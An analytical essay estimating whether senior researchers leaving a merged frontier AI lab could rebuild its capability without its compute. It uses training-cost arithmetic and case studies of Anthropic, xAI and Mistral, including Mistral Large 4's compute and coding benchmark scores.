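# Whether researchers who leave a frontier AI lab could rebuild its capability without its compute

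## The question and the quantities it depends on

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta and SpaceX also run large labs. They all need researchers who know how to build these models, and they need compute, the computing power used to train, test and run them. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that it depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

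Researchers can resign and work elsewhere, but the chips stay with whoever owns or leases them. This matters for proposals to merge the leading labs into one supervised body. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) leaves it very uncertain whether such a merger would be a good idea ("AGI" means artificial general intelligence).

Suppose a government carries out such a merger, combining OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their nearest rivals into a single entity. Fifty senior researchers dislike the terms and resign within a month. They know how their labs built the best models of the day, and they want to keep working together, but the merged entity keeps the chips. The question is what the fifty can build without those chips.

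Researchers who leave might match the frontier by building a model as capable as the consolidated entity's best. They might build sub-frontier models, which are capable and general but trail the best models of their time. Or they might build little, and their knowledge would spread only through papers, conversations and later jobs at other labs. The frontier also moves while they work, so if they take two years to rebuild the model they left behind, the consolidated entity may be well ahead by then.

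The relevant quantity for the middle outcome is the lag, which is the time between a frontier model reaching a score and another group's model matching it. The score usually comes from a composite index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. A single benchmark, such as a set of mathematics problems, covers one kind of skill and stops distinguishing strong models once they all solve nearly everything in it. The Epoch index measures general performance on tests, which differs slightly from general usefulness because a developer can tune a model to the kinds of questions used in benchmarks.

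### What a lab spends compute on

A lab divides its compute among experiments, final training runs and serving users. The final training run produces the model that the company releases. Experiment compute is used before that for trial runs at various scales, generating synthetic training data, testing ideas that may not work, and training whole models that are never released.

The final training run is the best-known part of a lab's compute spending, but it accounts for only a small share. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts it at 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Denain and Wu could make the same estimate for two much smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The final run's share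 was 22.6 percent of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3 percent of $216 million at Z.ai. These figures are rough. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent if its Hailuo models are excluded. All three figures are also shares of spending, and the final run's share of the computation performed is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

Serving users also takes a large share of a lab's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 split at roughly half for research and training and half for serving. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training that year and $2.7 billion on serving.

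A departing group that wants to compete needs all three. It needs experiments to test its choices together before the final run, and a large final run to turn its methods into a model. Investors can fund a lab without customers for some time, but serving can bring in enough revenue to buy the next round of chips. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion against compute costs of $5.6 billion, by Forlini's account of the filing. Training also increasingly involves the same kind of work as serving, because reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to run the model on tasks so that it can learn from how well it did.

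Even the labs with the most compute have to choose between uses for it. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, to free compute for other work (Albergotti, 2026, *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*). Compute-poor labs, which have roughly a tenth or less of the leaders' compute, face the same choices with far less flexibility.

### The size of a training run

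A training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes. When the model makes a prediction, it performs two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, and only those count as "active".

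GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest training run with a public estimate is the one for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3's.

These numbers are easier to grasp when converted into chips and money. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which can perform just under 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. No training run reaches that full speed. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, achieves 15 to 35 percent of it, and that renting one chip of this class costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 30 percent, a thousand H100s could train GPT-3 in about twelve days for less than $1 million.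 Training Grok 4 would take 100,000 of them more than six months and cost between $0.7 billion and $1.4 billion. The true cost would be higher, since reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does.

If the fifty researchers had $1 billion to spend on compute in their first year, they could rent between 38,000 and 76,000 H100s on the same assumptions. If they spent everything on one final run, it would be about the size of Grok 4's. If they divided the money as OpenAI did in 2024, with a tenth for final runs, the run would be between a seventh and a fourteenth of that size. The size they could manage between those extremes would depend largely on how many experiments they could skip because they already knew the results.

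### What leavers carry and what they leave

Anyone can use published methods, so a departing group's advantage begins with the unpublished ones. Its members know which training recipes their old lab settled on. They also know what failed and at what scale, and this knowledge may save them more compute than the recipes do. Denain and Wu reason that a lab behind the frontier can learn from the leaders what works, skip much of the exploration and put more of its compute into final runs. Their data support this only weakly, since MiniMax fits the pattern and Z.ai does not. Neither company is a good test of what a group leaving a leading lab could do, because that group would start with much better information than a rival gets from papers and rumor.

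Even outsiders can come close to matching a lab's work. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the example of a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. The same essay gives reasons for caution. A lab that fully understands a new method still has to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the leaders keep advancing in the meantime. Some methods, including the transformer design behind nearly all current language models, also give larger gains as training compute grows. Small-scale tests of such methods can mislead, and a researcher who remembers how something behaved on a huge cluster may be unable to check whether a new design behaves the same way.

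So the third thing departing researchers bring, judgment about which experiments to run, is most useful when they can run some. It also goes out of date, because the consolidated entity would keep experimenting after the fifty left and they would no longer hear the results.

Rebuilding the capability also depends on skill in running large clusters, where thousands of chips must work in step for weeks and a failed part can stall the whole job. Some of this skill is engineers' own knowledge, and some is built into software. Anthropic's filing describes a system that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across several cloud providers. According to Forlini's report, the company says the system took "years of significant investment to build". An engineer who helped write it could write another, presumably faster, though it is hard to judge from outside how much faster. A group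 with a single cluster of identical chips would need something far simpler.

The lab keeps its code, its chips and its weights, which are the parameters produced by its training runs. A group without the weights must train a model from scratch or start from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and modify. The lab also keeps its data, including cleaned text, records of human feedback and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The researchers also lose the lab's internal models, which is less obvious. Labs use their own models, some of them unreleased, to write code, produce training data and grade the output of other models. The fifty would have to use models they could download or that someone would sell them.

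### Frontier compute in 2026

According to Epoch AI's median estimates, at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab about 1 million, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 615,000. Some of these estimates could be far from the true figures. DeepMind's capacity could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips. If all five labs had merged on that date, the combined lab would have had about 6 million H100-equivalents. The departing group's billion dollars would have rented around 1 percent of that.

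The gap has probably since widened in absolute terms. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The world's supply is growing more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

Much of the new capacity goes into a few enormous sites. The largest by electrical power in November 2026 was the New Carlisle data center in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee followed at 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The order of the top two means little, since such estimates can easily be off by a few tens of percent,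 and Epoch AI's *AI chips* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front, so no departing group will build one from its first round of funding.

A site of this class can run many experiments at once. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center operating in December 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, more than twenty times in a month. A leading lab can now do a training run of that size as a trial.

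Less is publicly known about the training runs themselves. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4, from July 2025, still has the largest known training run, but the leading labs have disclosed little about their runs since early 2025, so larger ones may have gone unreported. If the trend has held, the largest run of late 2026 would be closer to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times Grok 4's.

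### Leaving without compute and never having it

The condition that "the consolidated entity keeps the chips" mostly means that it keeps contracts, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. The top five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A lab with enough money can add capacity very quickly if it finds a seller. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. By then, chip rental prices had risen about 30 percent within the year, so a newcomer would be bidding in a tight market.

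A group that leaves its compute behind and buys more later is therefore in a different position from one that never gets frontier compute. Most of the well-known labs founded by departing groups started on the first path, with investors willing to pay for compute and cloud companies willing to rent it to them. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate. Its models are good evidence of what skilled leavers can do once someone sells them chips, but much weaker evidence of what fifty people could do if a government shut them out of the market. Chinese labs working under American export controls are closer to that situation, though they did not start out knowing a leading lab's unpublished methods.

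## Anthropic and xAI: leavers who obtained frontier compute

In late December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. Colleagues followed over the next few months, and early in 2021 seven people who had worked at OpenAI started Anthropic. One of them, Tom Brown, had led the engineering of GPT-3. Two others, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had worked out scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a language model improves as its compute, data and size grow. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* traces the split to disagreements over safety, including how quickly to release frontier models.

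Anthropic's founders are probably the closest real match for the fifty researchers imagined earlier. They knew how OpenAI had built the strongest language model of the day and had good reason to expect that a much larger one would be much better, but they took no chips with them when they left.

### From OpenAI to Claude 3

Anthropic's first large investors were individuals, none of whom sold computing. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on risks from AI, led a round of $124 million in May 2021. By December, Anthropic had published experiments on a 52-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens. Estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, the training took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, two-fifths of the compute used to train GPT-3. A second round in April 2022 raised $580 million, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency businesses.

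Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but chose not to release it. Nobody outside the company could test it, so it is unclear how close it came to the best models of the time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August. Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4, which was clearly stronger.

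A few weeks later TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors it wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. The company planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best of the day and expected to spend $1 billion on it over eighteen months. Training would take on the order of 10^25 FLOP and use tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 took about twice that much compute, so the target would not have looked extravagant inside OpenAI. Anthropic also told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. If that forecast was right, a group that leaves in late 2026 would be too late to catch up.

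Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic in late 2022, and in February 2023 Anthropic named Google Cloud its preferred provider. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. In return, Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud provider and agreed to train future models on Trainium, a chip Amazon designs. The following month, Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion.

Amazon and Google both had commercial reasons to supply Anthropic with compute. Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019 and was its exclusive cloud provider, so every new ChatGPT user meant more business for Microsoft's data centers. Amazon was the largest cloud company but had no model of its own near the frontier. Having Anthropic as a customer would fill Amazon's data centers and show other customers that its Trainium chips could handle large training runs. Google's position was more unusual, because Google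 DeepMind competes directly with Anthropic. But Google's cloud business was smaller than Amazon's or Microsoft's, and Google had its own chips, called TPUs, to rent out.

Anthropic released Claude 3 on March 4, 2024. Its largest version, Opus, narrowly beat the original GPT-4 on a broad test of academic knowledge, with 86.8 percent against 86.4, and scored 50.4 percent against 35.7 on a set of very hard science questions. Those were Anthropic's own figures, and OpenAI had improved GPT-4 since its release. Later that month, Opus also edged past the newer GPT-4 versions on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, though the margin was small enough to call a tie. March 2024 is therefore the best date for when Anthropic first matched the best available model, three years and two months after Amodei left OpenAI. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 nineteen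 months before Claude 3's release, so the gap between the labs' internal work may well have been larger than their released models showed.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, that would have been enough to run between 12,000 and 25,000 chips all year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. So in the year before Claude 3, Anthropic could afford a training run of that size, with money left over for experiments and serving customers.

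### The contracts of 2026

Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute has since grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The company still owns very little. Tully (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that it spent only $482 million on its own buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026.

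The published totals for Anthropic's compute contracts kept rising as the company updated its filing. Forlini counted between $542 billion and $567 billion of future compute and infrastructure in the October filing, which left the overall total blank. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, arrived at as much as $750 billion once he included leased chips. On November 2, Anthropic filled in the total as $895.4 billion, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A week later the total was $900.9 billion, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

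Some of Anthropic's compute suppliers have stakes in its rivals. In November 2025 Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has signed supply deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Forlini points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's rivals, investors and customers as well as its suppliers. Anthropic warns investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs".

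The contract terms matter as much as the totals for anyone who hopes to repeat this. By Tully's count, Anthropic must pay for about 70 percent of $630 billion in contracts whether or not it uses the capacity. Suppliers want that kind of promise before they build, and a new group with no revenue can't credibly make it, so it would have to buy compute at short notice. In the third quarter of 2026, $5.0 billion of Anthropic's compute, about half the total, came under short-term commitments. Such compute "currently costs significantly more" than the multi-year kind, according to the filing, as quoted in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

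The agreements that Anthropic and SpaceX signed in May 2026 allow either party to leave on 90 days' notice, as an extract from SpaceX's share filing posted by Willison (2026) shows. A training run can easily last longer than that.

### The price of entry in 2021 and 2026

When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, the best language model was GPT-3, and repeating its training run was cheap by later standards. Lambda, which rents out chips and is now one of Anthropic's suppliers, estimated the cost in 2020. It assumed Nvidia's V100, the chip OpenAI had used, at $1.50 an hour and a realistic speed of 2.8 × 10^13 operations a second, a little over a fifth of the chip's maximum. The table compares that estimate with one for a run the size of Grok 4's, which uses the assumptions given earlier for the H100.

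| | GPT-3-sized run, 2020 | Grok 4-sized run, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 3.1 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Chip | V100 | H100 |
| Operations per second achieved | 2.8 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^14 |
| Chip-hours | 3.1 million | 460 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $1.50 to $3.00 |
| Cost of the run | $4.6 million | $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion |

The run's compute grew about 1,600-fold, but its price grew only 150-fold to 300-fold because each operation now costs a tenth to a fifth of what it did. Axios gave a slightly lower figure in late 2025, estimating that a frontier-sized run cost hundreds of millions of dollars and would soon approach $1 billion.

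Grok 4 is no longer new, however. If the largest runs are now ten times its size, as the growth trend suggests, one would cost $7 billion to $14 billion on the same assumptions. Anthropic's accounts suggest a lower cost. Kahn reports that the company spent $9.7 billion on research and development compute in the first half of 2026. At the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final runs took between 10 and 23 percent of such spending. If the same holds at Anthropic, all of its final runs in those six months cost about $1 billion to $2.2 billion. Newer chips do more work per dollar than the H100, which would explain some of the difference, and growth in training runs may also have slowed. For one frontier run, $1 billion to $2 billion seems a reasonable guess, though it could be off by a factor of two or three in either direction.

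A GPT-3-sized run needed a thousand V100s for a little over four months, which a startup could rent as a large but otherwise ordinary cloud customer. The leading labs of 2026 use sites of around a gigawatt, which Epoch AI estimates cost about $38 billion each. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80 percent of a data center's cost, which would be about $30 billion, leaving about $8 billion for the land, the building and the power supply. Anthropic has agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity, and with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another five, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. At Epoch AI's estimated price, ten gigawatts would cost about $380 billion to build.

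A lab that rents its compute doesn't pay that up front, so it is fairest to compare a lab's first funding with the price of a training run. Anthropic's first $124 million would have bought 27 runs of GPT-3's size. For a new lab to cover 27 runs at $1 billion to $2 billion each, it would have to raise $27 billion to $54 billion in its first round. A new lab wouldn't need exactly that margin, but Anthropic used it to pay for the staff, experiments and mistakes that come before a successful run.

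Anthropic did not have to find such a sum at the start, because the price rose as the company grew. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that the company had raised about $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. It had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money on net in nearly six years, because customers paid for most of its other spending. In November it raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). A group that leaves now would face the 2026 price immediately, without any customers.

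### xAI and Colossus

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, set up xAI in March 2023. The team he introduced that July consisted of himself and eleven researchers and engineers from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Tesla and the University of Toronto. They had excellent records, but unlike Anthropic's founders, they had not built a frontier language model together.

Their first model, Grok-1, came out in November 2023. xAI reported that it beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, but trailed models such as GPT-4 that were trained with far more data and compute. xAI rented 24,000 H100s from Oracle, a cloud company, for Grok 2, which came close to the leading models in August 2024. Musk then decided xAI would build its next cluster itself because he thought this would be faster.

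xAI had raised $6 billion in May 2024. At about $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s would have cost roughly half of that. The company installed that many in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and named the cluster Colossus. It says construction took 122 days, and the whole cluster was running by early September. xAI doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92 days.

xAI presented Grok 3 on February 17, 2025, five and a half months after the first 100,000 chips were running and 23 months after the company began. Epoch AI estimates that training it took between 4 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twenty times GPT-4's total. The size of the cluster makes this plausible: 150,000 H100s at 30 percent of full speed would perform about 4.6 × 10^26 operations in four months. An early version of Grok 3 went straight to first place on Chatbot Arena. OpenAI employees objected that xAI's published charts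 left out some of their own model's best results, so it is arguable whether Grok 3 led the field, but it was certainly near the front.

xAI reached the frontier by using an unusually large amount of compute. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size. A month before Grok 3, the Chinese lab DeepSeek had released R1, which used roughly a hundredth as much training compute and came close to OpenAI's best on some benchmarks. So xAI seems to have used more chips to partly compensate for weaker methods. It still needed a very good team, because few groups could have run a single job across 100,000 chips.

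xAI's later history suggests that compute has limits too. The company is now part of SpaceX, which was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 when it signed the Colossus rental deal with Anthropic. That deal is worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX may simply have more chips than it can use at the moment. Still, a lab that expected to earn more by running its own models on those chips would presumably have kept them. Anthropic had more demand for its models than it had compute to serve.

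### Whether talent was enough

Neither Anthropic nor xAI matched the best released models until it could train at their scale, so their records don't show that a strong enough team will reach the frontier wherever it goes. The same core group at xAI produced a model around the level of GPT-3.5 in 2023 and a frontier model fifteen months later. The most obvious change in between was the size of the cluster, though xAI also hired more people and learned from its earlier models. Anthropic's record is harder to interpret because it kept the first Claude private. With about $700 million in total funding, it may have come close to the frontier in 2022, when a frontier run cost over $100 million rather than $1 billion or more.

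Another reading is that talent attracts the money for compute, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two mattered more. Investors gave Anthropic $124 million in 2021, when it had no product or model and they could judge only its people. Later cases also fit this reading. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, raised more than $1 billion for his new lab, Safe Superintelligence, mostly on his reputation.

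This argument is largely right about Anthropic's first two years, though luck also played a part. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, and Anthropic might have had much less if his businesses had failed a year earlier. The argument is less convincing about xAI, where Musk's wealth and fame probably did more to attract money than the records of his eleven colleagues. It also leaves out the interests of the companies selling compute. Google and Amazon had seen working models before they invested billions, and both wanted a strong competitor to OpenAI among their customers. Microsoft's investment of up to $5 billion came with a contract for Anthropic to buy six times as much in computing. These companies may have admired Anthropic's researchers, but they also wanted business for their data centers.

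Investors funded Anthropic and xAI because they trusted the founders, and the companies could spend that money on chips because several suppliers were competing to sell them. A merger could remove that competition, depending on its terms, even if investors still trusted the founders. Axios concluded in late 2025 that even the smartest approach would fail without billions of dollars of infrastructure, and it expected large companies to buy some of the startups that ran short. The two cases can't show how far Anthropic's and xAI's people would have gotten with a tenth of the chips, because both companies could always find someone willing to sell them more.

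## Mistral: strong models from a few thousand chips

In April 2023 three French researchers, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded Mistral in Paris. Mensch came from Google DeepMind and the other two from Meta. All three had worked on getting more out of a given amount of compute. Mensch co-wrote DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which found that labs had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Lample and Lacroix helped build LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released in February 2023. Its 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the parameters.

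In June 2023, investors put €105 million into Mistral, which was a few weeks old and had no product. Anthropic had raised only slightly more in its first round two years earlier, but that could have paid for 27 training runs of GPT-3's size. Mistral's money would have covered only about one run of GPT-4's size.

### The early models

Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, has about 7 billion parameters. Mistral reported that the model beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model from that summer, on every test it ran. Mixtral 8x7B, released in December, is a mixture-of-experts model with 47 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. By Mistral's figures, it matched or beat both the largest Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on most tests. The company's valuation passed $2 billion that month, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Mistral AI*. But GPT-3.5 was a year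 old by then, and neither Mistral model came close to GPT-4, which had been out for nine months.

The company's first attempt to match the best models was Mistral Large, released in February 2024. It scored well, "though not quite as well as GPT-4", Willison wrote at the time in *Mistral Large*. A week later Anthropic released Claude 3, which did match GPT-4.

Mistral then competed more on price. In May 2025 it claimed that Medium 3 scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Medium 3 cost $0.40 per million input tokens, compared with $2.50 for GPT-4o and $3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Willison, 2025, *Medium is the new large*). GPT-4o was a year old by then, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been out for less than three months.

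### How much compute Large 4 took

Mistral's flagship models have become much larger since then. Large 3, from December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and Mistral trained it on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Large 4 has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Mistral released it as a preview on October 6, 2026, and published its weights on October 29. Mistral says it trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centers. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, rounds this to 4,000 and puts the training time at about two months.

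Mistral hasn't published the total compute, but the hardware allows an estimate. Two months is about 5.2 million seconds. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second on average, the sum is:

3,800 chips × 5.2 million seconds × 10^15 operations per second ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

The assumed speed is the weakest part of this estimate. A Blackwell GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision used earlier for the H100, so the estimate assumes 40 percent of full speed. Denain and Wu's range for pretraining was 15 to 35 percent, which would give a total between 0.7 and 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Some labs train at a lower precision that doubles the chip's top speed. If Mistral did so and reached 35 percent of that higher speed, the total would be about 3.4 × 10^25.

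The number of chips is also slightly uncertain. *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026) says that each of the 3,800 units combines two GPUs with a central processor, which would double the estimate. This is unlikely because Mistral says training used about 10 megawatts, according to *Europe’s Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China’s lead* (Stanciuc, 2026). Blackwell GPUs in Nvidia's large racks each draw around 1.8 kilowatts, including their share of the rack. At that rate, 3,800 GPUs need about 7 megawatts, leaving some for cooling and storage, while 7,600 would need about 14.

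A different check suggests a lower figure. Training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens, so 2 × 10^25 FLOP would mean that Large 4 processed 68 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025, one of the larger published totals. With 36 trillion tokens, Large 4 would have taken about 10^25 FLOP. The figure is therefore probably between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and one above 4 × 10^25 would be surprising.

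The upper end of the likely range is only about as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022, and a twenty-fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4. At the H100 rental prices assumed earlier, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would cost between $28 million and $56 million. If the fifty researchers with $1 billion spent a tenth of it on final runs, they could afford two or three of this size.

### Three more weeks of reinforcement learning

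Between the preview and the release, Mistral spent another three weeks on reinforcement learning. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28 to 41 percent.

This gain took surprisingly little compute. Deutscher reports that Large 4 generated 33 billion tokens a day while attempting tasks, and that Mistral trained on just under half of them. At two operations per active parameter to produce a token and six to train on it, that comes to roughly 8 × 10^21 operations a day. If the pace stayed the same, three weeks took about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, or half of GPT-3's training compute. At the speed assumed above, the full cluster could do all three weeks' operations in about twelve hours.

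So either the chips were idle most of the time or Mistral used only a small part of the cluster, and probably both. Coding tasks involve long pauses while programs run, and the same data centers were also serving the preview to users. This is encouraging for a departing group because it suggests that good practice tasks and software that keeps the chips busy can matter more at this stage than the size of the cluster. People who left a leading lab would know a lot about both, but they would have to build them again.

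### Large 4's coding scores

Mistral makes its strongest claims for Large 4 in coding. On launch day it published a chart of scores on DeepSWE 1.1, a benchmark from the company Datacurve. Each task gives a model a short request that requires a substantial change to a real software project. People write the tasks and the tests that check the solutions. A solution takes about 5.5 times as many lines of code as one in SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.

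Large 4 came first in Mistral's chart, one point ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and well ahead of Beam, from the American startup Reflection AI. Datacurve's public leaderboard shows quite different results. The table shows both sets of scores. The leaderboard scores are from September 22 and come from LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a page that collects results from several places.

| Model | Developer | Score on DeepSWE 1.1 | Where the score appears |
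|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% | Datacurve's leaderboard |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.8% | Datacurve's leaderboard |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 68.5% | Datacurve's leaderboard |
| Large 4 preview | Mistral | 62% | Mistral's chart |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 61% | Mistral's chart |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 57% | Mistral's chart |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba (China) | 51% | Mistral's chart |

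Part of the difference comes from which models Mistral chose to show. It compared Large 4 only with open-weight models, which is reasonable for a company selling one. But it also left out Kimi K3, which has open weights and a higher score.

The rest comes from how people ran the tests. A model needs a harness, a program that lets it read files, run commands and see the results, and a better harness can raise its score. Datacurve uses the same simple harness for every model and averages four runs. Franzen found that Mistral's figures for its rivals came from several setups. The 57 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, matches the result that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis got with OpenAI's Codex harness.

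The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers also affects its score. When Anthropic tested one of its models on DeepSWE in July 2026, the score rose from 57.7 percent at the lowest reasoning setting to 68.8 percent at the highest. Large 4's one-point lead over GLM-5.3 is small compared with that difference and doesn't show that Large 4 is the better model. Large 4's 62 percent would be enough for a place in LLM Reference's top 25 scores, but the model isn't listed there, so the figure still rests on Mistral's own testing.

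Large 4 had mixed results against the Chinese models on other coding tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the released version of Large 4 scored 41 percent, GLM-5.3 scored 40 and Kimi K3 scored 21, by Mistral's figures. Kimi K3 did better than Large 4 on DeepSWE, which is a good reason not to rank these labs on one benchmark. On FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's changes, Large 4 scored 19.7 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 19.3.

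Large 4 is much more clearly behind the leading American models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Mistral also published blind comparisons of models' code, in which graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on 64 percent of prompts but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78 percent.

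Large 4 is therefore about level with the best Chinese open-weight models at coding and well behind the best closed ones. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the preview also trailed open models from four Chinese labs on broader tests.

That is still remarkable for a model with GPT-4's training compute. Gemini 3 Flash, released by Google in December 2025, is far stronger than GPT-4, yet it solved only 5 percent of the tasks in the first version of DeepSWE. The two versions grade answers differently, but that can explain only a small part of the gap. Four years of better methods and data account for most of it, and Mistral had access to enough of them to build a useful coding agent on a 10-megawatt cluster.

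### Data centers and customers

Mistral responded to its shortage of compute by building its own. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* describes the service, which launched with 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips in a data center in Essonne, south of Paris. On the same assumptions as before, a two-month training run on all of those chips could reach about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly five times the estimate for Large 4 but less than a fifth of Grok 4's total.

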